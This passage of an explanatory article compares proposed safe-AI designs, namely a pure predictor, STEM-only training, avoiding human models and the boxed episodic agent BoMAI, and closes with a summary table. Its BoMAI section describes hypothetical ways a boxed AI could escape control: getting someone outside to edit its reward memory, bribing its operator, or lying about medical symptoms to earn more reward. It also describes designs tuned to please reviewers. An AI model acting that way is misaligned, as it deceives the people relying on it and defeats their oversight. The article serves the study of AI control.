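The guarantee is also relative to $P_n$, not to the truth. If nothing in the dataset suggests that a drug damages the heart, an honest Predictor will let the nine-day plan through. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. People also can't be sure of extracting everything the system knows. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims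 that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Bengio has since told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics can produce an agent with similar guarantees. Such an agent would address the complaint that a pure predictor is of limited use, but it would need its own safety case.

### Leaving people out of the training data

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a more direct restriction in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). "STEM AI" would learn only from problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and developers would inspect its internals to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Its goal would be to solve the problem in front of it, such as proving a theorem or predicting how a protein folds.

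In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give a reason for restricting an AI's world model that is unrelated to kidnapping or manipulation. They imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Officials examine the design and like it, but what they can conclude from their approval depends on whether the AI could predict what they would like.

Suppose half of all the designs it might produce are good. If the AI knows nothing about officials, they might approve 90 percent of good designs and 20 percent of bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

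$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 82\%$$

If the AI has a good model of the officials and shapes every design to please them, they might approve 99 percent of both good and bad designs. An approved design then has a 50 percent chance of being good, the same as before the review. People can therefore still check the work of a system that has no model of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a system of this kind that would write proofs for their verifiers. It would interact only with a theorem-proving program, and it could only add proved statements to a library. It would learn from mathematics and computer science and have no significant knowledge of anything else. Its goal is unusually easy to define, because a few hundred lines of code can check whether a proof is valid. The goal doesn't require $c$, because it is about symbols.

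The obvious objection is that the system can still learn about people from its data. The same proposal uses language models, which are trained on text about everything, to turn textbooks and papers into formal statements. Even computer science includes passwords, user interfaces and the tricks that attackers play on employees. Medicine is worse, since a paper about a cancer drug describes patients who dropped out, doctors who broke the protocol and a company that paid for the trial. A system that learns to predict such papers well will learn something about the patients, the doctors and the company.

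One possible reply is that the language model could finish its work before the prover starts to learn, so that only formal statements reach the prover. That would work well for mathematics. For other sciences, Hubinger suggests inspecting the network, which is only as reliable as people's ability to interpret its internals. He also points out that a system confined to science could still design another system that isn't confined to science. Kumar and Garrabrant treat avoiding human models as something to investigate. They don't claim that it makes a system safe, and no one has proved that it does.

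Confinement also limits the work a system can do. Hubinger judges each proposal partly by whether people could train the system as cheaply as its rivals and whether it could do the jobs they want from advanced AI. STEM AI can't advise a manager or negotiate a contract. It might find a molecule that kills resistant tumour cells, but it couldn't plan the clinical trial.

### The boxed episodic agent

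Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter took a different approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent, BoMAI, may model anything, but its goal stops at a door. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, reads what the agent writes and types in rewards. Each session is an episode of $m$ steps, and in episode $i$ the agent maximizes the expected value of

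$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{i,j}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the reward at step $j$. If the operator opens the door to leave, the episode is over and the agent gets no more reward from it. Unlike Hutter's AIXI, BoMAI has no use for power in the outside world, because nothing it arranges there can pay off before the door opens, and afterwards there is nothing left to earn.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks the world model that is most probable given everything it has seen, and plans with it until the episode ends. The model stays fixed during each search, as in the 2014 procedure, but the agent updates it between searches.

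The difficult part is making sure the agent picks the right model. In one candidate model, the reward is whatever number the operator types, while in another it is whatever number the computer's memory contains later, after the door has opened. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to get somebody outside to edit the memory. As long as nobody does, both models predict the same rewards, so ordinary experience cannot rule out the second.

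Cohen and his colleagues therefore give lower starting probabilities to models that need more computer memory to run. They assume that a model of the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone. Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* says that they tested this assumption empirically and that it replaced two weaker-looking ones from an earlier draft. Given their assumptions, they prove that BoMAI stops seeking power outside the room in the limit, which they call becoming unambitious, and eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would. A person also chooses its exploratory actions, because an agent that explored out of curiosity might try killing everyone to see whether that raised its reward.

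The proof gives no definite guarantee for any particular date. Cohen suspects that the agent would be unambitious throughout its life, but the argument for that is informal. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, adds that the algorithm is not practical and compares it to minimax, the method of playing a game by searching every possible sequence of moves. The room also has to isolate the agent while the door is shut. If the agent can affect the outside world during that time, through a cable or a bribed operator, that world becomes useful to it.

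When Cohen offered cash prizes for criticism of a draft, the most damaging comments were about usefulness. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Suppose they do, and the agent could earn one point for each of ten more questions. If it says yes, the operator leaves and the agent misses out on those points. If it convincingly says no, it gets them. Paul Christiano complained more broadly that the system gives answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. Someone who depended on it would fall behind people with less restricted advisers.

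Cohen granted that the agent can only do tasks that somebody can score before the door opens, though these include anything a program can check automatically. He also sketched a way to get better answers. After reading the agent's answer, the operator has to make a prediction about a randomly chosen question, such as whether a certain compound will suppress a certain protein. People later score the prediction against what happened, and the agent earns a reward for having helped.

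That would favour informative answers over plausible ones, but it would make the goal depend on the outside world again. To keep the agent unambitious, Cohen would allow it only models in which its answer has no effect on the events people use for scoring. One drawback he noticed is that the agent, if asked how to cure cancer, might reply that it doesn't matter, because the operator has more to learn about economics and is more likely to face a question about that.

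### The designs side by side

The table gives each design in its basic form, without the proposed extensions.

| | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI | STEM AI | Boxed episodic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the model contains** | Whatever the specification refers to, with people as a set of possible behaviours | Statements about anything, including people and the system's own published answers | Science, engineering and mathematics | Anything that helps predict what the operator types |
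| **What the goal is defined over** | Outcomes in the model, which must meet the specification | The match between the Predictor's answers and $P_n$ | Solutions to technical problems | Rewards within one episode |
| **Who may change the model** | Engineers and auditors, who then have to verify the system again | The training process, using a fixed dataset that engineers may enlarge for the next run | The training process, using data that developers choose | The agent, between episodes |
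| **Guarantee** | The system meets the specification, or violates it with at most a stated probability | Training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that does serious harm despite the guardrail | None, apart from the validity of any proofs that a program checks | The agent stops seeking outside power in the limit |
| **Main assumptions** | The model fits the world, and the specification captures what people mean by harm | Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them much | Developers can keep people out of the data and detect them in the model | The box works, and models of the outside world need more memory |
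| **Main cost** | Somebody has to build and audit the model | Honest mistakes and misuse remain | It can't plan anything that depends on people | Somebody has to be able to score its answers before the door opens |
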